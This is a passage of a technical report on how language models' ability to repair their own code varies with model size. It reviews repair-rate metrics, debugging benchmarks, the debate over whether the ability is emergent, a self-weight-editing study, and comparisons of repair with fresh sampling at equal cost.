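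Yang and colleagues also propose a single score that adjusts for the first-try pass rate, p. They assume that a model's chance of being right after revision is at least p if its first answer was correct and at most p if it was wrong. The pass rate after revision must then fall between p² and 2p − p², and the score is its position in that range on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means no change. Llama 3 8B gets 44.7 and Llama 3 70B gets 37.1, so the score still ranks the smaller model higher, while both rates suggest the opposite order. Reporting the two rates separately is safer.

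The last two rows of the table show two ways a score can stay flat, as StarChat-beta's did. DeepSeek 7B fixed and broke almost no programs, while Mistral 7B fixed about 4.6% of programs and broke about 4.9%. Training a model to revise less would help Mistral but not DeepSeek.

### Each model has its own leftover failures

The repair rate corrects for how many failures a model has, but not for how hard they are. In Arimbur's study, Qwen3 32B had the best first-try score on HumanEval but repaired only 8 of its 20 failures, a lower rate than every other model except Llama 3.1 8B. It ended with 12 unsolved problems, one more than Llama 3.3 70B. Much of the difference in their repair rates could come from easier problems that Qwen3 solved on the first try and Llama 3.3 70B solved on a second.

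If Qwen3 had failed nine more problems on its first try and then repaired all nine, its repair rate would have risen from 40% to 59% with the same final score. Something similar happened when Arimbur turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The software mixed reasoning into the code it extracted, which caused syntax errors. The first-try score fell from 87.8% to 75.0%, while the gain rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points and the repair rate rose to 56% (23 of 41 failures). Both measures made the model look like a better debugger, although its final pass rate fell from 92.7% to 89.0%.

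Arimbur attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's low first-try score on HumanEval partly to reasoning text that interfered with code extraction, so its 17.1-point gain, the largest of the seven models, includes some repairs of formatting faults. In a small trial on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 16%, and its initial score was probably due in part to the required input and output format. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B each repaired one problem in that trial.

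Leftover failures also get harder to repair within a single run. In Arimbur's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B repaired 10 of 54 failing HumanEval programs in the first round, 4 of the remaining 44 in the second, and then 1 of 40 and 1 of 39. A repair rate therefore also depends on how many rounds the evaluator allows. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) instead models the repair and breakage rates as constant from round to round, which implies that a model with no breakage and a repair rate above zero would eventually solve everything.

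Adnan and Kuhn roughly measured how the tasks left unsolved after repair differ between model sizes. They had each Qwen2.5 model write six new programs for every BigCodeBench task that its ordinary repair loop had failed to solve. At least one of the six passed on 26% of these tasks for the 7-billion model, 25% for the 14-billion model, 20% for the 32-billion model and 16% for the 72-billion model. One likely reason for the decline is that the larger models' unsolved tasks are harder. Adnan and Kuhn suggest another reason, which is that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again.

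Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found a similar pattern in school maths, where the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors when asked to check its work. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 43 of 148 (29%). Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Miscalculations made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, whose other errors came from misreading the problem or faulty logic.

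This is plausible, but the models classified their own errors, and 30 errors are too few to establish that DeepSeek's repair rate is lower. Li also tested correction only on wrong answers, so the breakage rate is unknown. DeepSeek had about 470 right answers, and breaking six of them would have lowered its overall accuracy.

If the problems that stronger models fail on the first attempt are harder, the repair rate is biased against those models. The two Llama 3 models' repair rates on MBPP, 36% and 71%, would then understate the larger model's advantage. Formatting faults can bias the rate in the opposite direction, as with Qwen3's thinking mode.

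### Giving every model the same faulty programs

An evaluator could compare two models only on the problems that both got wrong. The tasks are then the same, but each model still repairs its own program. One program may be a single character away from correct while the other uses a method that cannot work. Giving every model the same faulty programs removes this difference too. The first-try pass rate is then zero for every model, so the gain equals the repair rate.

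*DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,253 faulty programs in C++, Java and Python. Tian and colleagues collected correct solutions from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and had GPT-4 insert bugs of 18 types. They kept a program only if the original passed all of LeetCode's tests and the altered version failed at least one. To reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions in training, they used only code released from July 2022 onwards. A repair counts if the program passes the full LeetCode suite, including 8 to 100 private tests per problem.

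The next table averages their results within each of the four main categories, weighting each type of bug by its number of programs. Reference errors include wrong list positions and undefined names.

| Category | CodeLlama 7B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax (761 programs) | 23% | 50% | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| Reference (684) | 28% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
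| Logic (590) | 11% | 37% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Two to four bugs (2,218) | 5% | 35% | 50% | 47% | 62% |

The 33-billion-parameter model leads Llama 3 8B by 23 points on syntax errors but by only 2 on logic errors, so the apparent size effect also depends on the mix of bugs. The models differ in training too, and CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are about the same size, are further apart on logic errors than Llama 3 8B and the 33-billion-parameter model. A sixth model, Mixtral 8x7B, fixed only 13% of the logic errors, but Tian and colleagues note that some of its failures came from not following the required answer format, a problem that testing every model on the same bugs does not fix.

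The mix of bugs in DebugBench is also questionable. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, found that 832 of the benchmark's 1,414 faulty Python programs don't parse, so Python rejects them before running a line. These programs are an odd test of debugging, because most failures of current models are programs that run but return the wrong answer. Some programs also contain clues to the bug, such as a text value that reads "bug introduction". However, three programmers who inspected a sample for Tian and colleagues had judged 93% of the cases realistic.

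Szalontai and colleagues built MegaBugFix to avoid these faults. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on pairs of rejected and accepted programs by human programmers, so that the mistakes it inserted would be more natural, and discarded any output that didn't parse. Thirteen open models of up to 32 billion parameters did worse on the resulting 12,629 faulty programs than on three established sets of bugs. *RepoDebug* (2025) tests ten models of various sizes on the same bugs in whole code repositories and scores whether each model detects, locates and fixes them. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also measures how much of the program the model rewrites.

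Studies with fixed sets of bugs mostly find that larger models repair more bugs, but not in proportion to their size. *DebugRepair* (2026) reports that repairs rose steadily with size among the models it tested. But its method also raised the number of bugs Qwen2.5-Coder-7B repaired from 111 to 141, well ahead of the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size and close to GPT-3.5 without the method. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) also found that adding parameters did not necessarily improve repair proportionally, while further training on code helped.

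### What borrowed bugs leave out

A model is self-debugging only when it repairs its own program. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* that the difference between this and repairing someone else's program can be large. Their benchmark, BugSourceBench, keeps the tasks and tests the same and changes only where the bug came from. In one version, people made one to four small edits to a correct solution, and in another they edited a model's wrong program. The other two versions use wrong programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the larger gpt-oss-20b produced in real attempts at the task.

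Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair programs by having it insert bugs and fix them. The improvements they report for a better version of this training imply that the ordinary version fixed about 48% of the bugs in two sets planted by people and about 11% in two sets written by models. A person who plants a bug starts from a working program, so most of the code is still right, whereas a model's own failed attempt may rest on a misunderstanding of the task. An evaluator who used only planted bugs would therefore overestimate how well this model could repair its own work.

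Even among leading models, repair rates depend on which model wrote the bugs. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, models repaired 79% of the programs whose bugs came from GPT-5.1-Codex and 68% of those whose bugs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models can also pass the tests while making many unnecessary edits. When asked to make minimal changes, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the faulty programs, but only about 40% of the lines it edited needed to change. Qwen3-Coder-480B passed on 70%, and 66% of its edits were necessary. A model that writes good programs from scratch can score well by replacing most of the faulty program, so a size effect measured on a shared set of bugs may partly reflect skill at writing code rather than debugging.

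Tsui found that models have more difficulty with errors in their own maths answers than with errors from elsewhere. If the same is true of code, borrowed bugs also remove this extra difficulty, and a test that uses them will overestimate how well models revise their own programs without test feedback. Such a test can't measure breakage unless the evaluator mixes in correct programs without identifying them.

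Another drawback of public sets of bugs is that models may have seen the fixes in training, which *BenchChecker* (2026) examines for several popular benchmarks. Models can still fail to fix a bug after seeing its fix. Among 30 bugs that leading systems consistently failed to fix despite this advantage, the most common reason was that they looked for the bug in the wrong place (16 cases).

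## Is there a sudden jump with size?

Larger models usually repair a larger share of faulty programs, but *Reflexion* makes the stronger claim that this ability is emergent, which means that small models lack it and that their scores don't predict when it will appear in larger ones. If that is true, an evaluator can learn nothing about a 30-billion-parameter model's self-debugging by testing a 3-billion-parameter one, and small improvements to a small model may never produce a working debugger.

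The studies that come closest to testing whether debugging improves suddenly with model size found no clear jump. This is only weak evidence against one, because most of their methods were poorly suited to detecting it.

### What "emergent" means

The definition of an emergent ability given earlier comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). As models get larger, the score for such an ability stays at the level of random guessing up to some size, then rises well above that level. For program repair, random guessing scores practically zero, since a random guess almost never passes the hidden tests.

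Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it brings no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough. The claim about self-debugging takes this form, comparing the result of the repair loop with the model's first program. StarChat-beta's unchanged score of 0.26 would fit a model that is still too small to benefit.

Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear at sizes from 40 million parameters, for adding eight-digit numbers with written-out intermediate steps, to 540 billion, for a test of word meaning in context. One of their examples, closely related to self-debugging, is asking a model whether its own proposed answer is true. This beat the usual ways of predicting which questions the model would get right only at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

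They also warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. In one study, training on written instructions hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Another team soon got the same instruction-following behaviour from smaller models with a different design. So even if the 2023 models had a size threshold for self-debugging, the threshold for 2026 models could be very different.

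### How an all-or-nothing score can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones produce smooth and predictable curves. An exact-match score is discontinuous because an answer with one wrong digit gets the same zero as nonsense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how exact-match scores jump with model size, while the probability the model assigns to each correct token changes smoothly.

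*Brain in a Vat* (2023) expresses the argument as a power, xⁿ. If x rises steadily with model size, xⁿ stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. On a graph that shows only a few model sizes, the climb looks like a jump.

Passing every hidden test is a score of this kind. Suppose a successful repair takes four steps: the model recognises that the program is wrong, finds the faulty part, works out a correct change, and makes it without breaking anything else. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a complete repair is p⁴. The table shows four made-up model sizes, from smallest to largest, with p rising by 0.2 each time.

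| Chance of each step | Steps right, on average | Repairs if steps are independent | Repairs if steps succeed or fail together | Repairs if successes overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 24% | 70% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 66% | 90% | 60% |

The average number of correct steps rises by 0.8 with each increase in size. If the steps are independent, though, the repair rate rises from almost zero to two-thirds, with most of the increase at the largest size.

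A small benchmark makes this look even more like a jump. The smallest model has about a two in three chance of repairing none of 50 faulty programs, since 0.9919⁵⁰ is about 0.67. A researcher who saw no repairs would probably report that the model lacks the ability. Something similar could have happened with StarChat-beta, which failed about 121 of the 164 HumanEval problems. At a repair rate of 0.8%, it would fix about one of them and raise its score by 0.006, a change that can easily disappear when the score is rounded to 0.26.

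The numbers are only illustrative, and real steps are unlikely to be independent. Some problems are harder than others, so a model that fails one step on a problem is more likely to fail the rest. If all four steps always succeeded or failed together, the repair rate would equal p and there would be no jump. In a milder case, each step has a 60% chance of success on half of the benchmark's problems and no chance on the other half. The average is still 0.3, but the smallest model now repairs 6.5% of the programs instead of 0.8%, and it scores zero on 50 problems only about 3% of the time.

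Successes at different steps could also tend to fall on different problems. The curve would then be steeper than p⁴, and in the most extreme case the first three sizes would repair nothing. This kind of dependence seems less likely for debugging than the first, so the true curve is probably flatter than p⁴.

The apparent threshold also depends on the number of rounds. With four independent rounds, the success rates would be 3%, 23%, 67% and 99%, which moves the threshold down by about one size. Real rounds aren't independent either. Arimbur's 8-billion-parameter model made most of its repairs in the first round. A steep rise in the repair rate can also look like steady progress when measured by the repair gain. If the four models solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the problems on the first try and never break a correct program, their gains from one round are 0.6, 3.8, 9.6 and 13.1 points.

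Multiplying steps is one way to get a jump from smooth progress, and a pass mark is another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the model's underlying score as

$$z_s = a\log s + b$$

where s is the model's size. If a problem counts as solved only when z exceeds some threshold τ, the result switches from 0 to 1 at a single size, although z has no jump. A benchmark contains many problems, each with its own threshold, so the average rises gradually when the problems vary in difficulty and abruptly when they are all about equally hard. HumanEval's problems vary a lot in difficulty, which should smooth its curve.

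### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the scoring argument, noting that exact match on long answers can make a series of small improvements look like emergence. But they considered this explanation incomplete because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where the answer has only one part. On six tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answer rose even at small sizes where the usual scores stayed flat. That supports Schaeffer and colleagues, although it did not allow anyone to predict the size at which the usual scores would rise sharply.

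Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve tasks, performance improved smoothly as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and two sets of school maths problems. On these, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve.

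Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with two continuous scores: the probability the model gave to the right choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of all its probabilities. The threshold still appeared. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that such an improvement does not always mean the model is getting better at the task.

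Even if the threshold in loss is real, it is a threshold in size only when the amount of training data stays fixed. Models with the same loss performed alike whatever their size, and a smaller model can reach a given loss with more training data. The scores also climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the curve bends there, and a model just past that point would show only a weak ability.

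Some of these bends may also reflect the answer format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jumps on MMLU mainly to models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. If that is also true of Du and colleagues' models, the thresholds that remained under continuous scores are weak evidence about tasks such as debugging, where the model writes its answer freely. The maths tasks require free answers, but Du and colleagues did not test them with continuous scores.

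Another explanation for many jumps, from Zhao and colleagues, is that training depends partly on luck. They trained hundreds of small networks on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not.

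To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters, the researchers switched to a continuous score, the worst prediction error on any single token of the correct answer. The clusters remained. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Three layers was a real threshold, at which highly successful runs suddenly appeared, but a typical run succeeded only in larger networks.

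They found the same pattern in real language models. They took Qwen2.5 models, reset the top layers to random values 80 times, and continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into a group with almost no correct answers and a group that scored at or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter copies all scored around chance or higher. The split among the smaller copies also appeared in a continuous score.

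This matters for comparisons of released models, since a model family usually includes only one training run per size. Suppose the chance of a run learning to self-debug is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four increasing sizes. With one run per size, an evaluator has a 75% chance of seeing a clean switch, with failures up to some size and successes at every larger size. The switch would be real for those four models, but it could easily occur at a different size in a second set of runs.

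*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in performance as model size and training time increase, even when performance is measured by the probability of the correct token. It also reports that transplanting the activity of a few attention heads, which carry information between tokens, could bring out an ability before the model would normally have it. This suggests that some jumps happen when a specific mechanism forms inside the model.

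According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be genuine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, which seems right. None of these experiments involved repairing programs, though, so they show that a real jump in self-debugging is possible, but not that one is especially likely.

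### Users need programs that pass

Even if the jump is an artefact of scoring, the weakness of smaller models is real. Someone who asks a model to fix a program needs a working program, and a model that gets 1.2 of four steps right on average almost never produces one. The faulty odd-numbers program from the first section lacks only the five characters `[::2]`, so it would get a nearly perfect score for similarity to the correct text, but it returns 13 instead of 12.

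Smoother scores can also be poor measures of the result users care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. It tested a score that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, the number of token edits separating a model's answer from the correct one, and found that it was only loosely related to whether the answer was exactly right. The study also tried another smooth score, but converting it back into exact-match accuracy was too noisy to be useful.

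*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one score and climbs steadily under another. The answer is partly a matter of definition, but a developer's best response depends on the cause of the jump. A model that lacks a necessary mechanism may need different training or a larger network, whereas one that gets each of several steps right half the time needs to become more reliable. In the four-step example, a moderate increase in the success rate of every step, from 0.5 to 0.7, almost quadruples the number of repairs.

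However, improving only one step can leave the repair rate low. If the smallest model in the example improves from 0.3 to 0.9 at one step and stays the same at the others, its repair rate rises only from 0.8% to 2.4%. A developer could easily conclude that the training had failed, even though it had greatly improved the model at the targeted step.

### Self-correction during pre-training

The most detailed measured curves come from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, by the company Essential AI. It covers OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, using 40 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) whose training compute varies more than 700-fold. Each model received a question and a flawed chain of reasoning leading to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,", and then had to give its own answer.

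Two of the six tasks involve code. Both come from CruxEval, a benchmark in which the model reads a short Python function and either predicts its output for a given input or finds an input that produces a given output. Like debugging, this requires following what code does, but the model never changes the code.

The table shows the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The middle column covers errors planted by another model, and the last column covers the model's own errors on questions that every checkpoint of the same size initially got wrong.

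| Task | Planted errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|
| CruxEval, find the input | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| CruxEval, predict the output | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (a cleaned-up version) | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The average of 0.76 may look like evidence of steady progress, but a sudden jump can produce the same figure. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced and a share q of them comes after a perfect jump from one accuracy to another, the correlation is

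$$\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

A jump halfway along gives a correlation of 0.87, and one three-quarters of the way along gives 0.75. The real checkpoints were not evenly spaced, so these figures are rough, but they show that a correlation of 0.76 can't rule out a jump.

On five of the six tasks, all 40 checkpoints corrected at least one planted error, including a 7-billion-parameter model about 1% of the way through the training covered by the study. The models therefore had some ability to recover from planted errors at the start. This is a low bar, though, because a checkpoint needed only one success and the maths tasks had more than 8,000 questions each.

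When the models were given their own errors, only 21 of the 40 checkpoints corrected any on one code task and 22 on the other. This looks more like an ability that appears partway through training, but the questions were harder and there were far fewer of them. The 7-billion-parameter models had 276 questions on the task of finding the input, and a model that could correct 0.5% of its errors would correct none of them about a quarter of the time. Some checkpoints that corrected nothing may therefore have a small ability to correct their errors.

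The study also provides more evidence about compute than about size. It estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this formula, the last 7-billion-parameter checkpoint had received more compute than the first 32-billion-parameter one.

### Bug fixing in the CodeGen models

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, tested bug fixing in CodeGen, a family of code-writing models. The four models they tested had 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 faulty Java methods to fix, using three prompts. They found no emergence, meaning no sudden jump with size, in bug fixing, translating code or describing changes to it.

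Their method fits a straight line to the scores plotted against the number of parameters. It counts the result as emergent if the scores lie more than 0.10 from the line on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this cut-off beforehand by generating examples of smooth and emergent curves and finding a value that roughly separated them.

In their worked example, the four models exactly matched the reference solution on 0, 0, 0 and 1 of the 100 methods. They report a line with a slope of 0.007 per billion parameters and an average error of 0.032. But that line predicts a score of about 9% for the largest model, which scored 1%, so it can't be the best fit. The correct line, with x in billions of parameters, is

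$$\hat{y} = -0.0018 + 0.00068x$$

The slope in the example is therefore ten times too large. The correct average error is 0.0012, which O'Brien and colleagues give in their table of results, so the mistake seems to affect only the worked example.

The cut-off of 0.10 is a more serious problem. The largest model has 10 billion more parameters than the next largest, so it pulls the fitted line towards its own score, and even a huge jump leaves only a small error. The table shows the method's results for the measured scores and for three hypothetical sets of scores.

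| Scores from smallest to largest model | Average error | Emergent by this method? |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% (measured) | 0.0012 | No |
| 0.8%, 6%, 24%, 66% (four-step example) | 0.013 | No |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 0.060 | No |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 83% | 0.10 | Borderline |

If the three smaller models fixed nothing, the largest would have to fix about 83% of the bugs to cross the cut-off for average error. O'Brien and colleagues also used the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large deviations, and by that measure 68% would be enough. The method would therefore have missed most jumps large enough to matter. Fitting the line to the logarithm of size, as most scaling studies do, would lower the requirement for the average error to about 33%.

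The only bug-fixing results that crossed the cut-off did so because the 16.1-billion-parameter model's scores fell sharply. With one prompt and slightly altered programs, the model wrote one-line comments instead of code. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that this was mostly a formatting problem.

Exact-match scores were also so low that they hardly formed a curve. Exact match requires the same text as the reference solution, so it rejects correct fixes that are written differently. Their other scores measure similarity to the reference, and a model that copies the faulty method unchanged would often do well on those. They did not run any tests on the repaired programs. They acknowledge that similarity scores can fail to reflect correctness, that other prompts might have worked better, and that Wei and colleagues mostly saw emergence in larger models. These CodeGen models seem to have been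 barely able to fix the bugs at any size, so it remains open whether there is a sudden jump in models that can.

### Four models that edit their own weights

The most recent claim of emergence comes from Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters access to their own weights, the numbers set during training. Each model could write code to change its weights, run the edited version on practice maths problems, and read its own hidden states, the values that pass between its layers. It then decided whether to submit the edit. The steps are the same as in self-debugging: find a fault, try a change, test it, and keep or discard it. But the work falls outside this report's definition because the model repairs a network rather than a program.

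In a second task, Fan and colleagues copied each model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in the copy with noise. The damaged copies solved none of the problems. Each undamaged model then had to repair its copy, told only that some values were corrupted.

Each session is scored by how many of six steps the model reached: writing code that mostly runs, running itself, testing its edits, reading its hidden states, acting on the test results, and producing an edit that improves accuracy on new problems.

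| Model and task | Code that ran | Tests of edits | Reads of hidden states | Steps reached | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, own weights | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No edit |
| 4B, own weights | 88% | 17 | 0 | 3 | Edit withdrawn |
| 9B, own weights | 63% | 18 | 1 | 4 | 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, own weights, same token limit | 75% | 5 | 2 | 5 | Edit withdrawn |
| 27B, own weights, lower token limit | 88% | 15 | 5 | 6 | 57.2% to 58.3% |
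| 2B, damaged copy | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No edit |
| 4B, damaged copy | 37% | 12 | 1 | 3 | 0% to 0% |
| 9B, damaged copy | 69% | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0% to 0% |
| 27B, damaged copy | 92% | 9 | 2 | 6 | 0% to 33% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, since only the 27-billion-parameter model improved itself or repaired its copy. The final result does switch from failure to success between 9 and 27 billion parameters, but the number of steps on the models' own weights rises more gradually, with the largest increase between 2 and 4 billion.

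The steps don't show whether there is a sudden jump with size either, because each one is also pass or fail. On the models' own weights, the 9-billion-parameter model reached one more step than the 4-billion one because it read its hidden states once. On the damaged copies, the 4-billion model made one such read and the 9-billion model made none. The share of code that ran is a continuous measure. On the damaged copies it rose fairly evenly with size, from 1% to 37%, 69% and 92%, but on the models' own weights it went up and down.

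The comparison is also unequal because the 27-billion-parameter model got a second session and the smaller models did not. When all four models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, none of them improved itself, and the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit. It succeeded in the second session, where a limit of 4,096 tokens made each test faster and left time for more tests.

The 27-billion-parameter model then had eight more sessions, in which the software checked each edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. Two of these sessions produced significant improvements, of 4.0 and 6.6 points. One produced an edit with no clear effect, and in five the model submitted nothing. In total, the model improved itself significantly in 3 of the 10 sessions that Fan and colleagues report in full. Each of the three smaller models had one complete session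 on its own weights. Even if each had the same 30% chance of success as the largest model, all three would fail about a third of the time.

I would not conclude from this that the sizes are equally able.

The smaller models did not come close to succeeding. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise to their weights, and every edit that the 4-billion model tested reduced its accuracy to zero. While working on its damaged copy, the 9-billion model printed figures in which the corrupted matrix stood out by a factor of about eight, but it did not use them. The 27-billion model compared the matrices, identified the damaged one and limited its extreme values.

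The 2-billion model scored zero because about 90% of its code failed on its own weights, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". A clearer prompt might have changed that result at the same model size. The sessions make it likely that the 27-billion model is better at this kind of work than the smaller ones. But they aren't enough to tell a sudden jump from a steep climb, because they cover only four sizes, with none between 9 and 27 billion and mostly one session each.

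### Where a jump in self-debugging could still be

Self-debugging is emergent only if models below some size can't do it, and recent models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are already above that size when they are given correct test results. In Arimbur's experiment on MBPP, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model repaired 36% of its failing programs and the 70-billion-parameter one repaired 71%. Doubling the repair rate doesn't require a new ability. If a repair took four independent steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 77% to 92% would be enough.

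These figures cover only two sizes, so they can't rule out a steep rise somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters. But that rise would be from moderate ability to strong ability. A jump from no ability would have to happen in smaller models, at least for current model families and simple Python tasks. *Falsification, Not Exposure* reports that models below a few billion parameters have the most difficulty with feedback. Small benchmarks are also most likely to show a low repair rate as zero at those sizes.

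## Repair compared with fresh attempts at equal cost

A repair loop gives a model both feedback and extra tries. In Arimbur's main experiment, each model could write up to five programs per problem, and the repair gain is the improvement over a single first draft. Some of that gain might have come from the extra tries alone. To find out how much, researchers compare repair with resampling, which uses the same budget to generate new programs without showing the model the failed ones.

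### Why asking again helps

Codex had a 17% chance of passing the odd-numbers exercise with one draft. With two independent drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 31%, and with five it is 61% (1 − 0.83⁵). The model learns nothing between drafts, so the improvement comes from generating more of them and using the tests to pick out a correct program.

A fresh attempt can succeed where an earlier one failed only if it produces a different program. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, a fresh attempt should produce the same program, so resampling experiments use a higher temperature, often 0.8.

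Let p be the chance that a fresh draft solves a particular problem, r the chance that a repair of a failed program solves it, and c the cost of a repair measured in fresh drafts. Repair is the better use of the money if

$$r > 1-(1-p)^c$$

If a repair takes as much compute as a fresh draft, it is the better choice only when its success rate r exceeds the draft's success rate p, which is 17% on the odd-numbers exercise. If a repair takes three times as much compute, it has to succeed more than 43% of the time to beat three fresh drafts.

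Putting benchmark averages into this formula makes resampling look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance on each problem in the other half. It passes 50% on the first try. Most of the failures are hard problems, so a second fresh draft solves only 18% of them. A repair rate of 25% is half the first-try pass rate, but it would beat resampling if a repair took no more compute than a draft. The only safe way to compare the methods is to run both on the same problems.

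### Programs, output tokens and total tokens

"Equal cost" can mean several things. Take a task description of 100 tokens, a program of 100, an error message of 100 and an explanation of 50. A fresh draft uses 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens. A repair uses 300 input tokens, because the model rereads the task, its program and the error, and 150 output tokens. One draft followed by four repairs then buys a different number of fresh drafts under each way of counting:

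| Budget counted in | One draft and four repairs | Fresh drafts for the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 | 5 |
| Output tokens | 700 | 7 |
| Total tokens | 2,000 | 10 |

Counting programs favors repair the most, because it ignores the explanation and the longer prompt, while counting total tokens favors it the least. Input tokens are usually cheaper than output tokens because a model can process them in parallel, so the real cost in this example is equal to that of between 7 and 10 drafts.

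These figures apply when the model makes all four repairs. In practice, a repair loop stops when a program passes, so a comparison is fair only if resampling also stops at the first program that passes.

### Many first drafts or many repairs

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation*, set up repair as a tree. The model writes a number of first drafts, n_p. If none passes, the model sees the error message for each draft and writes n_fr answers, each containing an explanation of the fault and a repaired program. The tree succeeds if any program in it passes all the tests. They count its size in programs as

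$$k = n_p + n_p n_{fr}$$

and compare its pass rate with that of k independent drafts. Both methods used a temperature of 0.8. The tests that supplied the feedback also determined the score.

The experiment used HumanEval and 300 tasks from APPS, a harder set of Python problems ranging from introductory exercises to programming competitions. On HumanEval, Code Llama with 13 billion parameters gained up to 10% over its baseline. On APPS, GPT-3.5 gained only marginally and GPT-4 gained up to 8%. These percentages are relative, so if fresh drafts solve 65% of the tasks, an 8% gain is about 5 percentage points. That is small compared with the gains of 16 to 30 points that Arimbur measured against a single try on MBPP.

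GPT-4 did better on APPS when it wrote more first drafts and repaired each one fewer times. With ten drafts and one repair of each, its pass rate was 1.05 times the baseline. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times the baseline, even though this produced 22 programs rather than 20. Olausson and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the first drafts. More drafts make it more likely that at least one is close to correct, while ten repairs of a hopeless draft are mostly wasted.

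The first version of the study counted output tokens, including the explanations. With a budget of 7,000 tokens, roughly enough for 45 fresh drafts, repair raised GPT-4's score from 66% to 71%, but GPT-3.5 never beat its baseline at any budget. The revised version, published in 2024 as *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, counts programs in the main text and moves the token-based results to an appendix. The broad pattern is the same either way. But when the model worked through one draft and its repairs before starting another, as a person using a chatbot might, repair looked somewhat less useful, especially where fresh drafts already did well.

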